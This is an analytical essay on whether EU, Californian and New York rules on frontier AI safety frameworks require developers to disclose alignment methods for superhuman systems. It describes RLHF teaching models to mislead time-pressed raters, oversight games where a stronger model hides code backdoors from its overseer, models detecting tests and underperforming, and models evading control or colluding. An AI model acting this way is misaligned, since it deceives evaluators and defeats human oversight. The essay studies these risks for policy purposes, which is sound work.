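# Legal requirements to describe alignment approaches in frontier AI safety frameworks

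## What an alignment method for superhuman AI is, and whom the three sets of rules cover

Frontier AI safety frameworks are documents in which developers of the most capable AI models describe how they assess and reduce severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted rules under which the largest developers account for these risks in writing, both for the company as a whole and for each major model.

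One way to reduce such risks is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Current alignment techniques rely heavily on people judging a model's work, and they may fail once models produce work that people cannot judge. Whether a developer has an answer to this problem is important for assessing its safety plans, but it is not clear that any of the three sets of rules would lead the developer to disclose it.

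### Alignment and other mitigations

A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The developer can run a filter, a separate program that recognises the request and blocks it. The developer can also monitor accounts and close those whose users keep trying, restrict the most capable version to vetted customers, and secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that nobody steals a copy and runs it without the filter. Unlike these measures, alignment training changes the model, altering its weights so that the model itself declines the request.

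A developer may be able to prevent much of that sort of misuse without alignment, because the opponent is a person. In loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Filters, monitoring and access limits still help, and researchers in a field called AI control study how to use a model safely even if its aims are bad. But these barriers then have to work against the model itself, which gets harder as the model becomes better than its monitors at the task.

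So a developer could write forty accurate pages about its mitigations with hardly a word on alignment.

### Where human judgement runs out

The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of outputs from a model and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the main model until its outputs score well. This rewards whatever a rater would approve of, which matches good output only as long as raters can tell good from bad.

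A rater might have ten minutes to compare two versions of a program that moves payments between two databases. One version handles a connection that drops halfway through. The other loses the payment when that happens, but it is shorter, has tidy comments and passes the two tests the rater thinks to run. The rater may well prefer the second version. Thousands of such choices train the model to write code that passes a ten-minute inspection.

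Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They applied RLHF to models that answered reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The researchers did not set out to train misleading models, but RLHF made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. These raters were mostly short of time, which a developer can fix by paying for more hours, but more hours may not help if a system's work is beyond the raters' understanding.

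An alignment method for superhuman systems is a way of training or verifying a system's aims that should still work when people cannot judge whether its outputs are good. This problem can arise in one field, such as large software projects, while people remain good judges in others. Regulators have begun asking about a related problem. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

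Researchers have proposed several answers:

- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, on the bet that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.
- Iterated amplification: people and AI assistants split a hard question into parts small enough to check, and the next model learns from the assembled answers.
- Recursive reward modelling: AI assistants help people evaluate a stronger model's work, for instance by pointing out flaws, and the resulting judgements train that model.
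- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's flawed labels, in the hope that it picks up the intention behind them and not the mistakes.
- Interpretability: researchers try to read a model's aims from its internal computations, without relying on its outputs.
- Automated alignment research: AI systems do the research. This is a plan for finding a method, so a developer that has only this does not have a method yet.

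Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are forms of scalable oversight, techniques meant to let people, with AI help, supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to quantify such oversight by treating it as a game between an overseer and a stronger model trying to evade its supervision. They had language models of different strengths play four such games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a wargame, and a game in which the stronger side hides a backdoor in code and the overseer looks for it. From the results, they fitted curves that relate a model's general ability to its skill on each side of each game.

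They then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. The calculation allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the wargame, and the rates fell as the gap widened.

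The games are simple and the models are old, so nobody should apply these percentages to a real deployment. The variation between tasks is more informative, because the same general approach did more than five times as well on one task as on another. A developer who writes "we will use scalable oversight" has therefore left out most of what a reader would want to know.

### The European rules

In Europe the binding law is the AI Act. Article 55 puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models. In its 2024 text, the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

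The Code of Practice is voluntary and subordinate to the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the providers that Article 55 covers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A developer that agrees to follow the Code is a signatory. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, there is no deadline for signing, and a developer that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to prove compliance by other means. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter also presented it as one way of complying, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reproduces beside the text.

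In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, also reported that Meta had not signed. The listing may mean little here for some of the smaller signatories, because the Commission makes the safety chapter optional for providers that are not developing a systemic-risk model and do not intend to.

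The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional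 questions about Article 55.

In 2026, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the EU's rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Those rules concern particular uses of AI, and enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models still began on schedule.

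### The two state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

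The amendments also changed the start date from ninety days after the bill became law to 1 January 2027, the date given in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that this date still stood in mid-November 2026, when Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, and that the state had by then opened registration for large developers.

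Unlike the Code, the two laws apply without a signature. Both cover "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is covered as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. Most of the relevant duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions are the same in the New York text and in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian statute. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but this limit is unlikely to exempt any major company.

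The revenue test leaves an odd gap. A company could raise billions from investors to build a superhuman system and, while it sold nothing, would not need a framework under either law. It also would not have to report on the model until it let outsiders use the model for something other than development or evaluation. The public might particularly want to read such a company's alignment plans.

In California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The European maximum would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

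All three instruments cover loss of control. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They list a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way such an incident could happen. The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models also cover loss of control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. A developer therefore cannot ignore loss of control, but it may be free to address it with monitoring and security alone.

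The paperwork comes in two layers, a standing framework and a report on each model:

| Document | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, covering a developer's models generally | The signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it | A large frontier developer publishes it online and may redact trade secrets and security details |
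| Report on one model | The signatory submits a Model Report to the AI Office before release | The developer publishes a transparency report no later than deployment, alone or inside a longer document such as a system card |

A framework can last through several generations of models, though developers have to review it at least once a year under all three instruments. If a developer has a method meant for systems more capable than today's, the framework is the natural place to describe it. A report on a current model can be complete without describing the method, since that model may not need it. Smaller frontier developers in the two states write no framework, and their transparency reports need only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers add summaries of their risk assessments.

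### Two developers and four questions

Two hypothetical companies, Developer A and Developer B, sell equally capable models, use the same filters, monitoring and security, and train their current models on the same kind of human feedback. Developer A also has an alignment method for superhuman systems, supported by reasons and some evidence, while Developer B has no such method. Both truthfully file everything the rules require. A disclosure rule reveals whether a developer has a method only if these two filings would have to differ.

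Developer A may well describe its method even if no rule requires it, to reassure customers or attract researchers. If every developer with a method did so, readers could infer that a silent developer had none, and there would be little need for a rule. But A might stay silent because the method is a trade secret, or because its lawyers dislike putting a research programme into a framework when both state laws penalise a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. B's silence is therefore only weak evidence that it has no method.

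Both companies could file, word for word, a passage like "we train our models to follow instructions, test them for deception before release and monitor how people use them". Their filings would differ if a regulator asked each developer to describe how it expects to align models whose outputs its staff cannot evaluate, or else to state that it has no method, because Developer B could truthfully say only that it has none.

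The test concerns visibility. Developer A's method might fail, and B might be the more cautious company, with firm plans to stop before it builds anything it cannot align. To get at those differences a reader can put four questions to any framework or report:

1. Does the developer name an alignment method?
2. Does the developer explain why the method should hold when people can no longer evaluate the outputs?
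3. Does the developer give evidence for the method and state its limits?
4. Does the developer commit to a course of action in case the method is not ready?

Developer B can truthfully name RLHF as its method, because it uses RLHF. Explaining the method would be harder, because B would have to argue that human ratings still work once the raters can no longer judge, or concede that it does not know whether they do. A developer relying on nested oversight would need evidence from its own systems, including results on the kinds of task where the overseer usually loses. That evidence would include results like those of Engels and colleagues, both the 10% and the 52%.

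Developer B could give a good answer about what happens if no method is ready. For example, it could promise not to train a model beyond a stated level of capability until it has a method that passes a stated test. If the promise included a date or a threshold, the public would learn from it that B has no method yet and what B intends to do about it.

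## The case that the EU Code of Practice requires developers to disclose their alignment methods

There is a good argument that the EU Code requires signatories to disclose their alignment methods, although no measure explicitly requires them to name one. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of each model, and the Code treats misalignment as a possible cause of that risk. Their Model Reports must also describe every safety mitigation they have implemented. The argument is strong for a method that a developer has already used on the model it is selling. It is much weaker for a method that a developer is keeping for later systems, which is the only kind of method that distinguishes Developer A from Developer B.

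### Why signatories have to consider misalignment

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories must always assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For other kinds of systemic risk, signatories decide after some analysis whether their model poses them. The mandatory assessments were new for some companies. Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the Code, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that Meta's framework left out loss of control and that no company's framework dealt with all four risks thoroughly.

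Appendix 1.4 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines loss of control and lists possible sources of this risk. The first is "misalignment with human intent or values". Others include deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking.

Other definitions of loss of control omit its causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares the Code's definition with the one in the International AI Safety Report, which describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A developer using the Safety Report's definition could limit its discussion to containment, but under the Code's it would be odd not to ask whether the model is misaligned.

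The AI Act already linked control to alignment. Its Recital 110 includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international work had identified.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, which signatories draw on when they identify risks. The list includes model propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways. The first two are misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. Later entries include harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals and collusion with other AI systems.

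Signatories must then evaluate the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances include things such as access to tools). The "and/or" leaves some room to test mainly what a model can do and say less about what it tends to do. But the evaluations must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, and the Code counts it as deception if a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. Even a developer that tests only capabilities therefore has to consider whether its model is deceiving its testers.

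### What the Model Report has to contain

Measure 7.1 requires developers to describe at a high level how they made a model, "including its training method and data", and how the method and data differ from those of their other models on the market. The glossary defines "including" to mean that what follows is the minimum required, so a report that leaves out the training method is incomplete. If a developer switched from RLHF to training its models through debate, it would have to report the change.

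The developer must also describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A company that has one model check the work of a stronger one, as in nested oversight, would report that under this requirement. This is probably the closest the Code comes to requiring disclosure of scalable oversight methods.

Another compulsory item is the model specification, which sets out how the developer intends the model to behave. It covers the model's principles, how the model should rank them when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives before a user starts typing. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, called this a major change. Campos argued that if a developer writes down in advance what its model should do, it can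 see when the model does something else and improve the model.

However, a specification describes how a model should behave, while an alignment method is a way to make it behave that way. Two companies could submit identical specifications even if only one had any idea how to make a superhuman system follow them. Campos's feedback loop also depends on someone noticing when the model departs from its specification, which is hard if nobody can judge the model's work.

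Under Measure 7.2, a developer that decides to go ahead with a model has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". It also has to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer that relies on its model being well aligned would have to explain that reliance and say what could undermine it.

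Measure 7.3(2) most directly supports the case that developers must disclose their alignment methods. It requires signatories to describe all the safety mitigations they have implemented, how these meet the Code's standard, and their limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to spot. Suppose testers catch a model claiming to have run a test that it skipped, and the developer trains it on such cases until testers find no more false claims. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to make false claims that the testers miss. The drafters evidently expected some reports to discuss how alignment training can fail.

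Under Measure 7.5, signatories also report changes that affect how well mitigations work, such as a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) becoming harder for people to read. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about a similar problem.

The argument also draws on Annex XI of the AI Act, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to document, where applicable, the measures they took for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XI*). *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the drafters, reproduces a note assigning this part of the annex to Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. Measure 10.1 requires a detailed description of the model's safety mitigations, which the AI Office can request. If signatories document alignment by describing their mitigations,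 then alignment training must be one of those mitigations.

Annex XI also requires all developers of general-purpose models to record their key design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. The level of detail depends on the model's size and risk. A developer describing RLHF honestly would write that the training optimises for a prediction of what raters will approve, and that it assumes raters can recognise good work. An official could then see that the method might stop working where raters cannot.

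### What the drafters wanted

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues give the Code two specific objectives, which are to guide developers in demonstrating compliance with the AI Act and to enable the AI Office to assess that compliance. They add that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Because AI is developing so fast, they also want signatories to interpret each measure by its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

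Under this approach, if a developer relied mainly on training to prevent loss of control, a statement such as "we train our models to be safe" would not be enough, because the AI Office could not judge from it whether the risk was acceptable.

At least one of the Code's drafters had this danger in mind. In *EU CoP's Security Focus*, a talk given five months before the Code was published, Bengio (2025) warned that people could lose control of AI systems and that these systems might seek power or try to preserve themselves. He also discussed how hard it is to build trustworthy AI monitors for more agentic, potentially deceptive systems.

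None of this states that signatories must disclose an alignment method. Neither the objectives nor the chairs' statement published with the chapter mentions alignment methods. CSET, Papadatos and Campos all consider the chapter an advance on industry practice, but none of them claims that it requires developers to disclose how they would align superhuman systems. The case for such a requirement rests on the wording of the measures, which has a large gap.

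### The eight examples of safety mitigations

Under Measure 5.1, signatories must implement "appropriate" safety mitigations. The measure gives eight examples, some of which could be alignment methods.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | Could it be an alignment method? |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Partly: removing data that teaches bad tendencies can affect a model's aims |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | No: this blocks requests or answers |
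| Changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse some requests | Yes: this is alignment training, and RLHF belongs here |
| Staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users | No |
| Offering tools that help others reduce the risk | No |
| Techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour | Yes, if the guarantees cover what the model is trying to do |
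| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as identifying models and monitoring incidents | No: these govern how agents interact |
| Emerging mitigations, such as making chain of thought transparent or defending against a model that can subvert its other mitigations | Possibly: it depends on how the developer does it |

The entry on changing behaviour is the easiest for a developer to use. The Code's examples are training a model to refuse certain requests or to give unhelpful answers, and both mostly address misuse. Developer B's RLHF already fits this entry.

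Quantitative guarantees would be far more informative. If a developer could prove that a system would never disable its monitors, the proof would hold even if no one could follow the system's work. An alignment method for superhuman systems needs to provide something close to a guarantee like this.

Developers could implement the listed defence against subversion with or without an alignment method. One developer might train a model to have no inclination to interfere with its monitors, and check this by examining the model's internal computations. Another might use no alignment method and instead run the monitors on separate computers that the model cannot reach.

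Signatories do not have to use any particular item, because the measure lists the items as examples joined by "and/or". Campos likewise describes the safety and security sections as letting developers choose their mitigations but requiring them to reach certain goals. Measure 5.1 explicitly requires only one quality of mitigations, which is that they be robust enough under adversarial pressure. Its examples are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, which try to remove a model's safeguards. It has no matching requirement that alignment training keep working once raters can no longer judge the outputs.

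Campos considers this flexibility a strength. Each measure serves a broader commitment to keep risk acceptable, so a developer gains little by technically satisfying a measure while missing its purpose. But as CSET notes, developers set their own acceptable level of risk, though they must do so in advance. The commitment therefore requires a developer to find an alignment method only if the developer's own criteria make one necessary.

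### What "appropriate" and "state of the art" demand

The best reply to this objection comes from the glossary, which defines a measure as appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If a developer cannot keep the risk of losing control acceptable without an alignment method, then the method is necessary, and the developer has to implement and report it even if the examples are optional.

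The same definition also limits the duty. If filters, monitoring and access limits are enough for the model on sale, an alignment method for superhuman systems is not necessary, so Measure 5.1 does not require one. Both of our hypothetical companies would say this about their current models, and they might be right.

A mitigation can be appropriate by following best practice, using the state of the art, or doing something more innovative. The Code defines best practice as what developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks at a given time, so the standard depends on current industry practice. If no company has a way to align systems whose work people cannot judge, best practice does not include one, and Developer B meets the standard, as do all other developers.

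"State of the art" is more demanding. The glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", so a developer cannot meet it simply by doing what its competitors do. According to the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless the developer can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. Few developers could conclusively rule out loss of control, so on a strong reading Developer B must keep up with alignment research and use the best methods available.

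The Code's wording counts against this reading. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate a model, model the risk, estimate its size and test how well mitigations work, but Measure 5.1 requires only that the mitigations themselves be "appropriate". A developer could therefore apply a state-of-the-art test to a fairly ordinary training method. The drafters demanded the state of the art repeatedly elsewhere, and a recital that uses the word "often" is a weak basis for adding that demand here.

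Even if the strong reading is right, a "state of the art" requirement covers only the best technique available, which would be a partial one if no proven alignment method exists for superhuman systems. Developer B might have to add AI-assisted review of its model's work, for example, or tests that look for hidden aims. It could do both and still lack a method that works for a system far more capable than its reviewers.

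It is also hard to say which techniques count as state of the art. A supporter of nested oversight could plausibly call it the forefront of research. Developer B could plausibly reply that the technique succeeded about one time in ten on a simple game with hidden backdoors, so it is not "suitable" for its purpose. If B claimed that its own approach was state of the art, the AI Office could ask it to justify the choice under Measure 10.1, but B would not otherwise need to raise the subject.

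A framework can also follow the Code closely without settling whether developers must disclose their alignment methods. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, says it does not believe the draft is state of the art and warns that the draft may not fully comply.

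The AI Office could make the standard firmer. Campos expects it to update periodically what counts as state of the art, and thinks an official request that companies adopt a good piece of research could come eight to twelve months after publication. If Developer A published its method and the evidence convinced the Office, Developer B might have to adopt the method or explain why it had not. The method does little to raise the standard for other developers while A keeps it private.

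The Code provides a stopping rule for cases where no adequate alignment method exists. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A signatory that concluded it could not control its next model would have to restrict the model, hold it back or find better mitigations. This could prevent a great deal of harm if developers apply the rule honestly. But the rule only limits what a developer does with a risky model, so a developer can follow it for years without telling anyone that it lacks an alignment method.

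### Two reports on a model now on sale

Developers A and B each submit a Model Report on a current model, and the two models are alike in capability, training and safeguards. Developer A has tested its method for superhuman systems in research but has not applied it to this model.

Each company reports the same training process, which is training on a large body of text followed by RLHF. Their specifications may differ in tone or in which topics are off limits, but these differences are unrelated to A's method. If A had used the model in its research on overseeing stronger systems, A would have to mention that use, which might give a careful reader a hint about the method, but A would not have to explain the method in any detail.

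As justification, both companies could argue that the model cannot carry out a long plan without their monitors noticing, that it runs in an isolated environment, and that staff can shut it down. They could also cite *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible. The paper warns that mitigation may lag behind capabilities if people underestimate the risk, so it supports continued monitoring as well as release.

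This justification does not depend on the model having good aims, and the Code allows that. Signatories must test a mitigation more thoroughly the more their decision depends on it. A developer whose justification relies on monitoring must therefore test its monitors thoroughly, but can treat alignment training as a useful extra. The detail in its report should also be proportionate to the risk, so a developer that rates the risk of loss of control as low can write less about it.

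Both companies then have to state when their justification would no longer hold. They might name a model that evades the monitors in testing, a chain of thought that no longer reflects what the model is doing, or a customer giving the model much wider access to computer systems. These are useful warnings, and the company would have to update its report if one of them occurred. But Measure 7.2 does not require Developer A to add that it has a method ready if its justification fails, or Developer B to add that it has none.

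The list of mitigations is also the same, because Measure 7.3(2) covers mitigations that the developer has implemented, and A has not implemented its method on this model.

The result changes if A uses its method. Suppose A trained its current model through debate to try the method before it became essential. A would then have to report debate as part of the training method. If debate also served as a safety mitigation, A would have to list it as one, explain how it meets the Code's standard and state its limitations. Because the list must contain all the mitigations implemented, the AI Office could also conclude from the absence of such a method in B's report that B had not used one on its model.

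The Office still could not tell whether B had a method in reserve, because a complete list shows only the methods a company uses. Developer A had a method in reserve before it decided to try debate, and its report at that time looked the same as B's, even though the two companies differed in what they had available for later.

### What Developer B's statement of limitations would reveal

Developer B's main alignment technique has a serious limitation, so the duty to state limitations seems the most likely requirement to expose the gap. How much B must disclose about the limitation depends on whether it already affects the model B is selling.

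Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from a model after RLHF, which is the kind of limitation the measure covers. If Developer B's model writes programs too long for raters to check, the developer should report that raters miss errors and that its training may make those errors more convincing. An official reading this would have good reason to ask what happens as the programs get longer.

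If raters can still judge nearly everything the model does, B can argue that the limitation concerns some future model. A supporter of disclosure can reasonably answer that RLHF depends on competent raters, and that this dependence is a limitation even before a model's behaviour becomes too hard for them to judge. The measure refers to the "limitations" of mitigations without restricting these to problems that have already appeared, and the drafters asked signatories to interpret the Code by its purpose.

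The narrower reading still seems more likely to prevail. A Model Report covers one model's risks and the mitigations for those risks. The Code also has separate provisions on planned mitigations and more advanced models, which suggests that the drafters did not expect the limitations entry to cover them. Under this reading, B reports where RLHF falls short on the model it sells but not where RLHF would fail later.

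The broader reading would produce a more candid report, but it would not distinguish between the two companies. Developer B would write that RLHF works only while people can judge a model's outputs, and that more capable systems will need something else. Developer A would write the same thing, because it also trained its current model with RLHF. The statement would be true of every company that uses RLHF, including one with an excellent replacement for it.

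The AI Office could settle which reading is right without amending the Code. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance, and the chairs asked the Office to keep issuing guidance as AI develops. For example, the Office could tell signatories that the limitations of training on human ratings include the point at which raters can no longer judge the work. Developer B would then have to state that limitation in its report. The Office would still have to ask what B plans to do beyond that point to learn that B has no method for it.

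## The case that California's and New York's laws can be met without naming an alignment method

A developer can comply with California's SB 53 without naming an alignment method. The law requires large developers to publish how they approach mitigations but lets them choose the mitigations, so a company that relies on isolation and monitoring can describe only those. New York requires more detail on the same topics. This would probably lead Developer B to mention RLHF in its framework, but Developer A would mention it too, so readers still could not tell the companies apart.

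### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework and the transparency report both deal with catastrophic risks, so a developer's duties depend on how the law defines them. The harm has to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. According to AGORA's copy of the Californian statute, the risk can arise from developing, storing, using or releasing a model, and the harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

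- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

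The definition covers a model's evasion of control whatever the cause, including misalignment. A model might copy itself out of a test environment because its training gave it aims that nobody intended, or because an intruder told it to. The EU Code lists misalignment as a possible cause, but SB 53 lists no causes. A developer can describe how it would stop a model from escaping without discussing why the model would try.

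The single-incident requirement probably also excludes a gradual loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems and eventually cannot take them back.

### The ten topics in a Californian framework

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

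1. Standards: incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".
2. Thresholds: "defining and assessing thresholds" that the developer uses to tell whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds may have several tiers.
3. Mitigations: "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks", depending on the results of the assessments under item 2.
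4. Adequacy: "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company.
5. Third parties: "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to judge "the effectiveness of mitigations".
6. Updates: revising the framework, including what triggers a revision and when a modified model needs a new transparency report.
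7. Security: protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering and theft.
8. Incidents: identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them.
9. Governance: making sure that the company follows these processes.
10. Internal use: managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models.

None of the ten items mentions alignment or training. The statute refers to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning elsewhere, but only to count their computing power towards the threshold for a frontier model. It does not define "mitigation". Unlike the EU Code, it also gives no examples of mitigations and does not require developers to describe a model's training method.

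The word "approaches" also gives developers leeway. A developer's approach to applying mitigations could be mostly procedural, covering, for example, when it adds safeguards, who approves them and how test results affect the choice. Readers would expect the developer to name the safeguards too, but the wording does not clearly require even a partial list.

Legislators and supporters described the bill in similar terms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the day before the Assembly passed the bill, says that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures but requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said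 in July that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies write that companies simply have to be "transparent about the approaches they are using". Californian courts can consult such material when a statute is ambiguous, and it favours leaving the choice of mitigations to the developer.

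Alignment could still enter a framework through the item on standards. If a standards body published a standard for describing alignment methods, developers would have to describe how they approach incorporating it. Developer B might answer that it had read the standard and not adopted it, which would still give readers some information.

### What the transparency report adds

When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, its transparency report has to summarise:

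- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model.

Mitigations have no separate entry in the list of what developers must report, so they fit best under "other steps". What a developer reports there depends on what it promised in its framework. If Developer B promised to isolate any model above a certain threshold, it reports that it isolated the model. If Developer A left its method for superhuman systems out of its framework, it has taken no step under the framework that involves the method, so it has nothing to report about it.

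A framework with little detail therefore leads to a report with little detail. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but expressly does not require it.

### An entry that Developer B could publish

Under the mitigations item, Developer B could truthfully write:

> We test every model against the thresholds in the previous section. If a model reaches the threshold for weapons, we filter requests and answers about weapons and close the accounts of people who keep making such requests. If a model reaches the threshold for autonomous crime or for evading control, we run it in an isolated environment, limit its access to tools and have a second model review its actions. Staff can shut it down at any time. We do not release a model until the safeguards for its threshold are working.

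This entry very likely complies. It names mitigations, links them to threshold test results and covers all three kinds of catastrophic incident in the definition. It leaves out RLHF, which B uses on every model, but SB 53, unlike the EU Code, does not require developers to describe every safety mitigation they have implemented.

A much shorter entry might not satisfy the law. If B wrote only that it "applies mitigations appropriate to the level of risk", it would be repeating the statute, and the attorney general could reasonably argue that B had not described how it does anything. The statute does not specify how much detail is enough. Developers have a reason to stay near the minimum, because they must comply with whatever they publish. If B promised that a second model would review every action, it could break the law whenever the reviewing model crashed and the main one kept working.

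The lack of an alignment method would most likely come up under the item on adequacy. If B's next model could evade its monitors, an honest review would find the monitors inadequate, and B would have to ask what else could keep the model under control. But the framework only has to describe how B conducts the review. B could write that a safety committee examines the test results before each release and can delay the release. The law sets no standard of adequacy, so the committee would apply B's own.

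The third-party item would reveal little more. B could write that it pays an outside firm to try to defeat its monitors. The firm would test B's existing safeguards and would have no reason to mention an alignment method B doesn't use. A developer that used no outside testers could probably say so and still comply, since the transparency report only has to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

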